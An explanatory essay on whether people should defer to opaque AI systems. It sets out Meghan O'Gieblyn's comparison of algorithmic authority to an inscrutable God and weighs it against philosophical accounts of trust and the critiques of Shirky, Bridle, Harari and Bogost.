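# Accepting decisions from AI systems nobody can explain: the "blind faith" debate

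## What it means to defer to a system nobody can explain

People now act on many answers from computer systems whose workings nobody can fully describe. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. A system is called *opaque*, or a *black box*, when the people who use it, and often the people who built it, cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Writers disagree about whether anyone should accept answers from such a system. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn compares doing so to a believer's acceptance of an inscrutable God. Others hold that it can be perfectly sensible if the system has a good record or there is some independent way to check it. Still others argue that accuracy does not settle what an institution owes the people it judges. These writers use "trust", "faith" and "authority" to mean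 several different things, so the terms need defining before the arguments can be compared.

### How a neural network becomes opaque

Suppose a bank's programmers write a loan-screening program by hand. One line rejects any applicant who earns less than a set amount and has missed more than two payments. If a rejected applicant asks why, a clerk can open the program and point to that line.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high enters as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every one of these by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and an adjustable constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. With 100 such units and ten output units that each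 score one digit, the network has 79,510 weights and constants. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

Nobody chooses those 79,510 numbers. Training starts from random values. A computer runs a picture through the network, compares the result with the correct answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves each one a little in that direction. After many thousands of rounds, the network can classify digits it was not trained on. The engineers wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but did not specify what distinguishes a seven from other digits.

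Engineers can see every weight in the network and, with enough patience, could redo the whole calculation on paper, but they wouldn't find anything a person would recognise as a reason. Each answer depends on a great many weights, which also contribute to many other answers, and there is usually no single number that stands for a feature such as "has a horizontal bar at the top". Larger networks are far harder to explain, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Researchers have worked out what some parts of trained networks compute, but nobody has a complete account of a large one.

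The philosophers of technology Longo and Kudina (2026) say in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* that this opacity is not a defect. A network is useful because it finds patterns across more variables at once than human intuition can handle, and for the same reason people cannot follow how it works. This is right about the hard cases, but not every useful model has to be opaque. Some tasks can be done with an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation.

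### Secrecy, illiteracy and mathematics

People also find systems other than neural networks impenetrable. In a 2016 article that much of the later literature builds on, the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity.

One source of opacity is secrecy. In *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, a post on the law blog Madisonian, Frank Pasquale, the law professor who later popularised the phrase "black box", complained that the public cannot inspect Google's ranking formulas because the company treats them as trade secrets. He suspected that the formulas also change too fast for a snapshot to reveal much about their biases. Another source is lack of technical literacy. If a city published the code of the program that calculates housing benefit, a claimant who cannot read code would learn nothing from it, although any competent programmer could explain it to her in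 an afternoon. The last source is the nature of machine learning itself. Burrell's example was a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even an expert with full access to it cannot restate what its middle units do as steps that a human reader of handwriting would recognise.

The three kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A legislature can force a company to disclose its formulas, and an adviser can read code on a claimant's behalf, but neither does much to make a trained network understandable. A single commercial system may well be opaque in all three ways, so when a company says that nobody can explain a decision, it is worth asking whether the obstacle is the mathematics or a trade secret.

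Longo and Kudina think the metaphor of a black box waiting to be opened is misleading. People use it both to say that we do not know how a system works and to complain that the public cannot scrutinise it, then assume that solving one problem would solve the other. But the public may not understand a released file, and ride-share drivers develop tactics against Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. The drivers are a good example but a favourable one, because they see prices all day and can compare notes. Someone whom a bank refuses once, on the basis of a single score, has very little to experiment with.

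### Relying, trusting, deferring

Deferring to a system means accepting its answer in place of one's own judgment, which differs from relying on the system or trusting it. A radiologist *relies* on a scan-reading system if she lets its scores set the order of her work but still examines every scan herself. She *trusts* it once she stops questioning that order. She *defers* to it when she sees no tumour on a scan, the system marks one, and she writes "tumour" in her report.

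The distinction between relying on something and trusting it goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Suppose a colleague passes your door every day at five to noon, and you start using him as a signal to leave for class. If he doesn't appear one day, you may be disappointed but have no grounds for complaint, whereas you would feel betrayed if he had promised to knock. Baier concluded that we can rely on objects but trust only people, and most philosophers since have agreed that only agents can be trusted. On that view, people who say they trust a neural network are either speaking loosely or referring to the company that made it.

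In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as other people, as climbers trust their ropes. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground because she has nowhere else to put her feet, but she tests each step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. Nguyen defines trusting a thing to do its job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will perform with a disposition to turn aside questions about that acceptance. It can give way, but it is harder to dislodge than an ordinary belief, so one uneven paving stone does not make people distrust pavements.

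Nguyen presents this attitude as one kind of trust, alongside trust between people. The attitude exists whether or not we call it trust, so a philosopher who thinks trust in a rope is only a metaphor can reserve the word for people. It is the attitude at issue when someone asks a chatbot a question and acts on the reply.

An unquestioning attitude need not be a blind one, because it can rest on evidence. A climber may decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times, while Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him and has no reasons for doing so. Neither asks questions, but only the child's trust comes near *blind faith*, which is deference that rests on no evidence of reliability and would not respond to evidence against it. Nguyen also distinguishes trust from faith as the philosopher Lara Buchak describes it. A person with Buchak's kind of faith deliberates and sets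 the contrary evidence aside, whereas a person who trusts does not start deliberating.

Another of Nguyen's examples matters for measuring these attitudes. Esi studies the fallibility of memory and admits that her own is fallible, but she never doubts her recollection of what she had for breakfast. She trusts her memory, because the test is whether she questions particular memories when they come up. By the same test, someone who tells her friends that chatbots make things up, but acts on every answer she gets from one, trusts it.

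Nguyen thinks that creatures with limited time and attention cannot live without this attitude. Accepting a trusted source means "deferring to deliberation that was run elsewhere", and the conclusion arrives without its supporting reasons, much as a remembered conclusion does. This makes people vulnerable, since Google can alter its search engine without telling anyone, and those who let it steer their attention will not notice. Most accounts of trust involve such vulnerability, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes it in its first rough definition. Opaque networks add a further difficulty because they may have no reasoning in a form that a person could assess. A doctor's advice also comes without most of its reasoning, but a patient who asks can usually get some of it.

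Two more terms describe well-founded trust. *Warranted trust* is supported by adequate evidence, whether or not anybody can explain the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" more broadly, to include trust that is merely plausible. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how often the system is right about the kind of case at hand. A radiologist with calibrated trust might accept the system's diagnosis of a common fracture but double-check its diagnosis of a rare tumour.

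### Authority over belief and authority over action

A junior radiologist might write "tumour" because her hospital requires her to follow the AI system's reading, yet still believe that the scan was clean. She accepts the system's authority over what she does, but not over what she believes.

A source has authority over belief when it is better placed than its audience to know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers whether some AI systems have this authority in their own fields, and finds good reasons to think they do. They can be more reliable than their users, and the gap resembles the one between an expert and a layperson, who often cannot follow the expert's reasoning either. The paper calls a strong version of this idea "AI Preemptionism". On this view, a user should treat the output of a recognised authority as a *pre-emptive* reason, one that replaces her own reasons instead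 of being weighed alongside them. For example, if a system flags something on a scan, a radiologist who weighs its verdict against her own judgement looks again and may still conclude that nothing is there. If she treats the verdict as pre-emptive, she no longer counts her own reading of the scan as a reason.

Authority over action belongs to whoever can settle what happens, and the law separates it from authority over belief in a similar way. Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* notes that common-law systems distinguish binding precedents from persuasive ones. A judge must follow a binding precedent even if she thinks it mistaken, while a persuasive one moves her only as far as it convinces her. The parallel is loose, since a pre-emptive reason to believe requires more than persuasion, but it shows that people can be bound by a decision they don't believe is right, which talk of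 trust tends to obscure. A woman whose loan application fails on an automated score may think the score absurd, and she still does not get the loan. The bank has to decide whether to trust the score, but what matters to her is whether the bank must give her reasons.

### Shirky's "algorithmic authority"

A group can also give a system authority that no single member could give it. The writer Clay Shirky described how in a 2009 blog post, which P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* quotes at length. He defined "algorithmic authority" as the decision to treat an unmanaged process as authoritative. The process extracts value from "diverse, untrustworthy sources", and no person vouches for the result. His examples included Wikipedia and PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

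Such authority grows in stages. First, a tool combines material that nobody has fully vetted and publishes the result without a manager's approval. The results turn out well, and people come to trust them. Then the members of a group notice that the others trust the tool too, and from then on the group accepts looking something up there as answering the question. Shirky saw this authority as a matter of degree, from good enough to settle a bet in a bar to good enough for a dissertation defence, and he placed most uses in 2009 near the lower end.

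*Clay Shirky on trust, Web, algorithms, authority* preserves Shirky's opening example, a bare assertion that Khotyn is a small town in Moldova. (It is in fact in Ukraine.) A reader deciding whether to believe him would look for people who vouch for him, and would then need a reason to believe those people. Shirky added that since nobody can be right all the time, it is much better to be wrong "on good authority", because then the mistake is not your fault. That gives people a motive to defer that has little to do with accuracy. If a loan goes bad, a loan officer who followed the score that every other bank uses can defend her decision by pointing to it, but she has no such defense if she overruled the score.

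Shirky used "algorithmic authority" to describe systems that aggregate human contributions, though he allowed that the name might need replacing, since Wikipedia is not algorithmic in the way that PageRank is. The term also has a broader use, for the authority of any automated process whose output people treat as settling a question. Chatbots fit even his narrower description quite well, because their makers train them on enormous quantities of text of uneven quality and nobody reads a reply before the user does.

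Pasquale replied in Madisonian that people's attention partly creates this standing. A society that obsesses over the top results in Google News makes them important, so its obsession doesn't show that they were important already. Shirky's own account allows for this problem, because if authority is a social agreement, a group can agree on a poor source. He cited the credit-rating agencies, which everybody accepted and which performed badly. Everyone's deference to a system is therefore weak evidence that the system deserves it.

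### Where the parties divide

Part of the dispute is factual, because O'Gieblyn's comparison is strongest if people really do defer blindly. Psychologists call one way of deferring badly *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated cue over contrary evidence or to miss what the automation does not flag. A radiologist shows this bias if she reports a tumour because the system flagged it, despite clear evidence against it in the scan, or if she overlooks a tumour because the system did not flag it.

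People may instead follow a system because it has usually been right. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, have grounds to say that it is, even without an explanation. They then need a *track record*, a measured history of successes and failures on known cases, that carries over to new ones. A constant risk is *distribution shift*, a change between the cases used to test the system and those it handles in use.

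For some outputs, the system's general reliability hardly matters because a user can test the answer itself. *Verification* means checking a particular output without trusting the system that produced it. If a network outputs possible factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them together to check. Nobody can do the same with a prediction that a borrower will default in four years. The parties to the debate disagree about how many important decisions can be verified.

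One side holds that an institution which refuses someone a loan or a benefit owes her reasons, however accurate its system is, and that she needs *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. The other side asks what she would gain from reasons if the decision was right. The reasons available from an opaque system are usually a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a person or another program produces afterwards. When a chatbot describes how it reached its answer, it is producing more output of the same kind, and the description may not match the calculation that caused the answer. A rejected applicant who receives such an account can dispute the reasons it gives, but those may not be what caused the decision.

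## The case that opaque AI is accepted as believers accept divine will

A bank that cannot explain why its system rejected an applicant can still tell her that the system has learned from millions of loans and judges them better than any loan officer. Meghan O'Gieblyn heard similar answers long before she wrote about computers. She told Nautilus that she grew up in an evangelical family and studied theology at the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago, but left after two years because she had come to doubt the Christian God. One of her difficulties was predestination, the doctrine that God decides before people are born whom he will save. In On the Media's *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, she recalls her professors admitting that this might seem unethical to her, but saying that God's ways were higher than ours.

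In *Good Shepherds*, a 2019 essay in The Believer, O'Gieblyn compares the God of her professors with deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. The subtitle describes programmers accepting the decisions of machines "with blind faith" and asks whether AI is our new god. She took the comparison further in the "Algorithm" part of her 2021 book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*. In Publishers Weekly's *Finding Meaning* (2021), she complains of "historical amnesia" among critics of technology, who were debating AI without noticing that philosophers had long ago argued over many of the same questions.

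### AlphaGo's unexplained move

The essay opens in Seoul in 2016, where Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, was playing a five-game match against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. In the second game AlphaGo made a move so odd that, as O'Gieblyn tells it, everyone in the room thought it was a mistake. A former champion called it "not a human move". AlphaGo's creator could not explain the move, and the program won the game and the match.

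IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its engineers knew how it chose its moves. In *New Dark Age* (2018), a book about how computing makes the world harder to understand, the artist and writer James Bridle attributes that win to brute force, since Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. O'Gieblyn argues that machines have long outdone people at particular tasks but have only now become too complicated for their own makers to understand.

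Engineers can explain more about AlphaGo than this suggests. O'Gieblyn writes that nobody programmed it with rules, but its programmers did give it the rules of go and a procedure for searching through possible continuations. Its sense of which moves were promising came from networks they trained, first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. After the second game, David Silver, who led the project, looked up the program's figures for the odd move. The program had estimated a chance of about one in ten thousand that a human expert would play there, but it chose the move because its search rated the resulting positions highly. That explains how AlphaGo came to play the move, but it would not help a go teacher show a pupil why the stone belonged there.

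Lee won the fourth game after finding a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely. The program replied with several strange moves that turned out to be blunders. People watching could not tell whether a strange move was brilliant or bad until they saw who won. The result of a Go game is known within hours, but when a bank rejects a loan applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid.

### Job's demand for reasons

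O'Gieblyn discusses these systems alongside the biblical Book of Job, in which a blameless man loses his children, wealth and health. His friends insist that he must have sinned, but Job knows he has not and demands that God tell him the charge. God finally speaks to him from a whirlwind, but instead of giving a reason, asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. O'Gieblyn summed up this reply for On the Media as "your human mind is too small". Job withdraws his complaint and admits that he spoke of things he did not understand.

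She noticed a similar reply when people began to worry about deep learning in courts, hospitals and finance. A common defence was that the systems had far more data than people and could understand the world in ways that people cannot. *The Data Deluge* (Bownds, 2023), a blog post of excerpts from her book, includes a passage in which she compares people to Job if they are refused a loan, lose a job or receive a probability of cancer without learning why. She says that several critics had already cited Job.

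Job also complains that there is no arbiter who could lay a hand on both him and God, and an applicant who can't appeal her score could say the same. His friends infer from his suffering that he must have done wrong, and an applicant who concludes from her rejection that she must be a bad risk is reasoning the same way. The reader knows that the friends are mistaken, because in the opening chapters God lets Job suffer to settle a dispute with Satan over whether his piety is sincere. But the book doesn't simply recommend submission, since at the end God rebukes the friends who defended him and tells them that Job, unlike them, spoke rightly.

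Jag Bhalla notes in *Why Data Isn't Divine*, his 2021 review of O'Gieblyn's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that she also contrasts Job with Ivan Karamazov, the doubting brother in Dostoevsky's novel. Ivan says that no divine harmony is worth the tears of one tortured child. He is willing to suppose that God's reasons will be revealed at the end of time, but he rejects the arrangement anyway. So O'Gieblyn objects to inscrutable authority both because it gives people no reasons and because its reasons, if they ever came, might rest on a standard that no human being should accept. A better explanation of the bank's network would address only the first objection.

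### From a God open to reason to an inscrutable one

Most medieval theology described a God easier to understand than the one who spoke to Job from the whirlwind. Thomas Aquinas and others in the thirteenth century held that God had made an orderly world and that human reason could grasp much of that order, including why theft or murder is wrong. In the fourteenth century some theologians, most famously William of Ockham, emphasized God's freedom more. They held that an act is right because God commands it, and that he could have commanded otherwise. O'Gieblyn calls this doctrine nominalism and follows it to the Reformation. Martin Luther wrote that God's justice would not be divine if human beings could judge it to be just by their own standards. John Calvin taught that God saves some people and damns others for reasons he keeps to himself. In a reader's review titled *God, Human, Animal,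 Machine by Meghan O'Gieblyn*, Recto (2022) especially liked O'Gieblyn's comparison between Calvin's alien God and machine learning.

In *AI Book Club recording of God, Human, Animal, Machine*, Johnson (2026) explains nominalism as the idea that whatever God calls good is good, and another member of his book club rightly tells him not to conflate it with Calvinism. The view that God's will makes acts right is usually called voluntarism, while nominalism in the strict sense is the view that general terms such as "justice" are only names people use to group particular things. Scholars have long attributed versions of both to Ockham, which is why popular histories confuse them.

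The inscrutable God of Ockham and Calvin was less arbitrary than O'Gieblyn's comparison requires. Ockham distinguished what God could have done from what God has bound himself to do, and thought believers could count on the second. Calvin denied that he imagined a "lawless god". He held that God has good reasons that people are in no position to see.

This matters to the comparison because a withheld reason is different from no reason at all. Calvin's believer trusts that there is a justification for what happens to her. When a bank says that its network understands loans in ways people can't, it suggests that the network also has a justification, one too deep for people to grasp. Nobody knows that it does, so the description is unwarranted. The network certainly performs a calculation, but the result may reflect something real about who repays, or only an accident of the bank's old records.

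O'Gieblyn bases her link between theology and engineering on the work of the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he argued that when theologians stopped believing that God had made the world for human benefit, people had to find another basis for knowledge, and that many "new" ideas since then answer questions left over from medieval Christianity. In the excerpts that Bownds gives, O'Gieblyn goes further. She writes that AI "began with the desire to forge a god", and that it is no coincidence that the result resembles the God who caused the trouble. That is hard to reconcile with the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, in which four researchers asked for money to spend a summer on getting machines to use language and solve problems. Blumenberg's argument also fits hers awkwardly, because he rejected the idea that modern thought is theology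 in disguise and believed that the moderns had inherited religious questions but worked out their own answers. His history gives a reason to look for resemblances between AI and theology, but the resemblances don't show that anybody worships AI.

### The argument in steps

O'Gieblyn writes as an essayist and doesn't number her claims. Set out formally, they run roughly as follows.

1. Banks, courts, hospitals and other institutions now make important decisions with systems that nobody can explain.
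2. When someone asks the reason for such a decision, the only answer available is that the system knows more than people do.
3. Anyone who accepts a decision on that ground alone submits to a higher intelligence whose reasons are closed to her, as Job did and as Calvin taught believers to do.
4. People who submit in this way stop working out for themselves what is just and what makes a life go well, and nobody else can do that for them.
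5. So people who accept these decisions treat opaque systems as believers treat an inscrutable God, and they ought not to.

The first half of the conclusion describes how people behave and depends on the first three premises. The second half also depends on the fourth, which comes from the end of the book's "Algorithm" part. In that passage, which Edwards (2021) quotes in *All the Eternal Questions*, O'Gieblyn writes of abdicating "our duty to create meaning from our empirical observations".

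The second premise is the easiest to attack, because a bank may be able to offer evidence instead of an assurance, such as a ten-year record of the system predicting defaults more accurately than its loan officers did. In No Small Endeavor's *Are robots going to destroy humanity?*, O'Gieblyn grants that opaque systems tend to be right much of the time in many fields, but says that people still have to put a certain amount of faith in each answer.

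The fourth premise is true of some decisions and not of others. A radiologist who defers to a system about whether a shadow is a tumour has not given up deciding what justice is, but a judge who lets a system decide how long someone should spend in prison has come much closer to doing so. O'Gieblyn told Nautilus that she thinks the main appeal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do anything people can do, is the hope of a godlike figure that would settle our political conflicts and moral debates. The premise is strongest against this hope, because anyone who used a machine that way would be handing over the work that she says people must do themselves.

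### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about religion and learning machines more than fifty years earlier in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He asked whether a creator can play a serious game against its own creature. His examples included the contest between God and Satan in Job and a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He called people who admire machines for their own sake gadget worshippers. He suspected them of wanting to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device that they don't fully understand but that seems objective, a motive that has little to do with awe. Shirky made much the same point in 2009 when he said that it is better to be wrong on good authority.

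Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried about programs that nobody understood. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large systems that teams of programmers had patched for so many years that nobody still knew how they worked or what criteria they used to reach their results. The organisations that used them could not do without them, and nobody dared change much for fear of breaking them. People had written every line of these programs, so O'Gieblyn dates the problem too late when she says that machines surpassed our understanding only with deep learning. However, a patient programmer could in principle have recovered the rules in the systems Weizenbaum described, which nobody can do with a trained network.

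Weizenbaum also held a stricter version of O'Gieblyn's fourth premise. He thought people should not give computers certain tasks, including any that call for wisdom, even if computers could do them. This objection doesn't depend on opacity, so he would have found a fully transparent sentencing program just as unacceptable.

### "Correlation is enough"

O'Gieblyn's argument matters more because some people do tell others to stop asking for reasons. Her main example is Chris Anderson, who was editor of Wired when he published "The End of Theory" in 2008. Anderson pointed out that Google ranks web pages by counting the links between them, without needing a theory of why one page is better than another. He thought science could work the same way. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote, in a line that Issues in Science and Technology quotes, and he declared that correlation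 was enough. O'Gieblyn also cites a manager of Google's translation software who boasted that nobody on the team that built the Chinese version knew any Chinese.

Her book includes the proposal that we should stop trying to understand the world and "trust the wisdom of algorithms", but Edwards makes clear that she is paraphrasing Anderson and disagrees with him. The cuts in the excerpts that Bownds published can make the proposal look like her own opinion.

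Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, replied at the time that "the point of a scientific theory is not that an angel will appreciate it." Theories exist so that people can understand something, and a science that gave them up would leave people out. That is a good account of what theories are for, but it doesn't show that Anderson's method would fail on its own terms. A more practical objection is that correlations are little help in predicting what would happen if somebody intervened, even if a bank can use them to predict what will happen when conditions stay the same. A lender might find that people who have recently phoned a debt adviser are more likely to default, but that doesn't mean they would default less if they stopped phoning.

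Anderson was writing about scientific research, so his claim shows only that one prominent editor thought research could do without explanations. He did not say that a rejected borrower should go without an explanation. O'Gieblyn connects his claim to hers through institutions that adopt his attitude along with the technology.

In a passage reproduced in *Dataism* (2016), a post on the website MetaFilter, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes how authority passes from the gods to human beings in the modern era and then begins to pass to algorithms and big data. He calls the creed behind the second change "Dataism". It measures the worth of anything by what it adds to the processing of data. In *Homo Deus* he compares it with Christianity. As Christians held that people can't understand God's plan, Dataists hold that "the human brain cannot fathom the new master algorithms". O'Gieblyn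 quotes this and says his analogy is virtually the same as hers.

Harari describes this creed without advocating it, and he explains its spread differently from O'Gieblyn. Humanists told people to consult their own feelings about whom to marry or how to vote. If an algorithm became better than people at predicting which choices would make them happy, they would have a reason to consult it instead. Harari's Dataist may be terribly mistaken about what matters in life, but she follows the system because it has been right before, so her trust isn't blind in the way O'Gieblyn's argument requires.

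### Bridle and faith in the machine

In the same excerpts, O'Gieblyn writes that Anderson's approach leads to "a return to a premodern epistemology", epistemology being the theory of what counts as knowledge. She told No Small Endeavor that it was a "pre-Enlightenment epistemology", in which people have to rely on mysterious forces such as the stars or oracles, and added that she was not the first to say so. Bridle expresses much the same worry in the book *New Dark Age*, but attributes the dark age to a glut of information, which people expected to make the world clearer and which has made it harder to follow.

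In *New Dark Age*, Bridle comes closest to O'Gieblyn's argument with the sentence "Faith in the machine is a prerequisite for its employment." Bridle argues that computing happens out of sight, inside a case or in a distant building, and that most people would not understand the code and data even if they saw them. Large systems also combine so many programs that no one person ever sees the whole. Anyone who uses such a system therefore has to take its workings on trust, which Bridle thinks reinforces automation bias.

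One of the book's examples is the SSEC, a calculator that IBM installed behind plate glass in a former shoe shop on East 57th Street in New York in 1948. Crowds could watch it run day and night for months without knowing that it was simulating a hydrogen bomb. The operators of ENIAC, a slightly older machine, could tell what stage a weather calculation had reached from the three-note jig that the card shuffler played. But the crowds in New York didn't know what the SSEC was doing because the work was a military secret, and IBM's engineers could have told them.

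Calling faith a "prerequisite" is too strong if it means blind faith. A radiologist who still examines every scan herself uses the system without any faith in it. The claim is more plausible for tools that are useful only if people don't check them. A driver who confirmed each turn on a paper map would gain nothing from satellite navigation. She needs the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, but that attitude can rest on years of arriving in the right place. In Bridle's account of airports, nobody can board when the booking and passport software fails, because the security rules no longer allow for paper. Passengers therefore have to use the software to fly, even if they have no faith in it.

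Bridle recommends cooperating with the machines rather than rejecting them. In the chapter on machine learning in *New Dark Age*, Bridle proposes adding a fourth law to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, that a robot must be able to explain itself to humans, but concedes that we have already broken it. Bridle's model for cooperation is a form of chess that Kasparov devised after losing to Deep Blue, in which each side is a person working with a computer. Bridle reported in 2018 that a skilled player with a modest machine could still defeat the strongest program playing alone. Human partners now add very little to the best chess programs, though playing alongside a machine may still teach people something about how it plays, which was Bridle's other reason for recommending cooperation.

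### Testing the comparison

The comparison with divine will fits best for the person affected by the decision. She gets no reason for an important decision, and the people she asks tell her that the system makes better decisions than people do. She can't inspect the system or take her case to a different one. It makes little difference to her whether the system is opaque because of its mathematics or because a company refuses to publish its formula, as with COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use.

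The comparison with religious faith holds much less well for the bank. A lender can test its system on thousands of old loans whose outcomes it knows, count the errors, and compare them with those of a rival system or the lender's own staff. If the results are poor, it can replace the system or switch it off immediately. Nobody can do any of this with God, and Deuteronomy forbids the Israelites to put him to the test. The subtitle of O'Gieblyn's essay attributes blind faith to programmers, but they are the least convincing example, because testing models is a large part of their job.

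Tests can mislead. *New Dark Age* retells a story, which Bridle thinks is probably apocryphal, about an army network that learned to find tanks hidden in a forest. It did perfectly on photographs it had never seen but no better than chance in the field. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny morning and those without on a cloudy afternoon, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers in the story had trusted a bad test, but they found out that they were wrong and knew what to do about it. Job had no comparable way to find out whether God was treating him justly.

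Ordinary users of chatbots fall somewhere between the bank and the applicant. Johnson, a technical writer, admits in the book-club discussion that the more he uses AI, the more he leans "towards submitting, sadly". He also says that when he checks technical documents, he runs the same query about five times, until the answer is consistent. He therefore isn't taking answers on blind faith, but his check is weak because a system can make the same mistake five times in a row. He probably trusts AI more than his evidence justifies. He is only one reader, and it would take experiments to find out whether most people are like him.

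The comparison is also unfair to believers, many of whom would deny that their faith is blind. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that the assent of faith is by no means a blind movement of the mind, and Catholic theologians cite miracles, prophecies and the history of the Church as evidence. A sceptic may think the evidence bad, but it is a mistake to describe people who offer grounds as though they had none. Calvinists, too, have a reason to accept decisions they cannot understand, since they believe that the one who makes them is perfectly good, which nobody believes about a credit-scoring model. Someone who submits to an opaque system merely because it is opaque and clever can offer less justification than these believers can.

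### Idols

Another difficulty with the comparison is that Job's God doesn't make mistakes, whereas O'Gieblyn insists that AI systems do. In the chapter after Job's, as Bownds excerpts it, she describes machine learning as "prone to errors that are all too human", because it learns from records of human decisions. She cites an Amazon delivery service that skipped black neighbourhoods, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began denying the Holocaust less than a day after joining Twitter. If these systems copy our own habits, they can't also be alien minds whose reasons are beyond our understanding.

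In Issues in Science and Technology, Bhalla writes that O'Gieblyn shows technology companies "undue deference" by taking their claims about medical AI at face value. He cites a study in The BMJ, which found that 34 of 36 programs for detecting breast cancer were less accurate than a single radiologist. That count dates from 2021, so it is weak evidence about the programs hospitals use now, and the companies' claims about accuracy have since held up better than he expected. But his criticism doesn't depend on the count, because assuming from the start that AI's judgment is better than ours makes it much easier to compare AI to God.

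In her later chapters, O'Gieblyn draws on Hannah Arendt to suggest a way out. In a 1963 essay on space travel, Arendt imagined looking at the earth from so far away that human activity would resemble the behaviour of rats, and cars would look like a natural part of their drivers, as a shell is part of a snail. From that distance, technology seems to happen to our species, and it becomes hard to remember that people chose it. On O'Gieblyn's reading, Arendt objected to crediting the things we make in our own image with access to higher truths, not to making them.

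The religious word for that mistake is idolatry. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning, and that putting something humans made in God's place is idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak. The note describes AI as only a pale reflection of humanity, since people design it, supply the material it learns from and keep it running. It concludes that people who deify AI are worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work.

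Idolatry is a better comparison than the one with Job. Engineers can test an AI and switch it off, which is a problem for critics who say that people treat it as an inscrutable God, but not for those who say that people treat it as an idol. An idol is an ordinary object that its makers could melt down whenever they liked, and the charge is that people have forgotten this. The comparison also fits a machine that repeats our prejudices better than it fits one with superhuman wisdom. And it allows for the oracles that O'Gieblyn keeps returning to, since the oracle at Delphi had a staff who took the fees and handled the answers. In *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, Wenger asked her what people should be thinking about as AI spreads, and she wondered whether we want tools or "some kind of oracle".

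The Vatican has a stake in this debate because it believes in a real God whose place AI might take. O'Gieblyn, who doesn't share that belief, thinks the place should stay empty and people should work out meaning for themselves.

### Accepting algorithms as mysteries

Her essay ends with a plea for humility that draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. She asks people to give up the wish for certainty, and for an intelligence that could supply it, and to accept life as an irreducible mystery. An obvious objection is that people could accept algorithms as irreducible mysteries too. We already live with many things we don't understand, including one another, and it is hard to see why a computer should be the exception.

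The retort works against anyone who objects to opacity as such, including O'Gieblyn in some of her remarks about black boxes, but it doesn't answer her complaint about authority. A farmer whose crops fail in a drought may never know why the rain stopped, but nobody decided to ruin him or expects him to obey. A bank chooses its scoring system and expects the applicant to abide by the result, even though in some cases it could have chosen a system that a person can follow. The applicant can accept that she will never understand the network's arithmetic and still ask the bank why it uses that arithmetic to judge her.

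## The case that religious language hides the people in charge

Some critics think that an applicant who sees the bank's system as a kind of god is less likely to put that question to the bank. They argue that talk of gods and oracles makes a product the bank bought and switched on sound like a higher power, so people don't look for someone in charge of it. The media scholar and game designer Ian Bogost made the best-known version of this case in *The Cathedral of Computation*, which The Atlantic published in January 2015, four years before O'Gieblyn's essay.

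### Replacing "algorithm" with "God"

When people talk about algorithms, Bogost suggests replacing the word with "God" and seeing whether the meaning changes. One headline he quotes, "Algorithms rule the world", becomes "God rules the world", which sounds just as natural. He concludes that our supposedly algorithmic culture is "not a material phenomenon so much as a devotional one".

Bogost's exercise of replacing "algorithm" with "God" is too easy to pass as a test for worship, since "money" would fit the headline equally well. But the replacement makes no sense in another sentence he quotes, "Google announced a change to its algorithm," because that sentence names an owner who can alter the algorithm at will. The exercise is better at finding sentences that leave out the owner, which are the ones that matter to Bogost's argument.

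Bogost thinks the word "algorithm" makes many separate things sound like one. Getting a rubber duck into a shop takes Chinese factory workers and diesel fuel for ships and trucks, even though the duck looks as if a machine simply stamped it out. Google's search engine similarly depends on data centres, security guards and financial markets. In a passage that The Living Library reproduces, Bogost adds that online maps require satellites, privacy law and people who drive cars with cameras on the roof.

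His most telling example is Netflix, which offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how viewers would rate films. The contest ended in 2009, but the winning method did little for the service. Netflix came to rely more on very specific genres, such as "Emotional Hindi-Language Movies for Hopeless Romantics", and paid people to watch films and tag them with the details that define those genres. A viewer who credits "the algorithm" for a good recommendation overlooks the taggers and the managers who told them what to look for.

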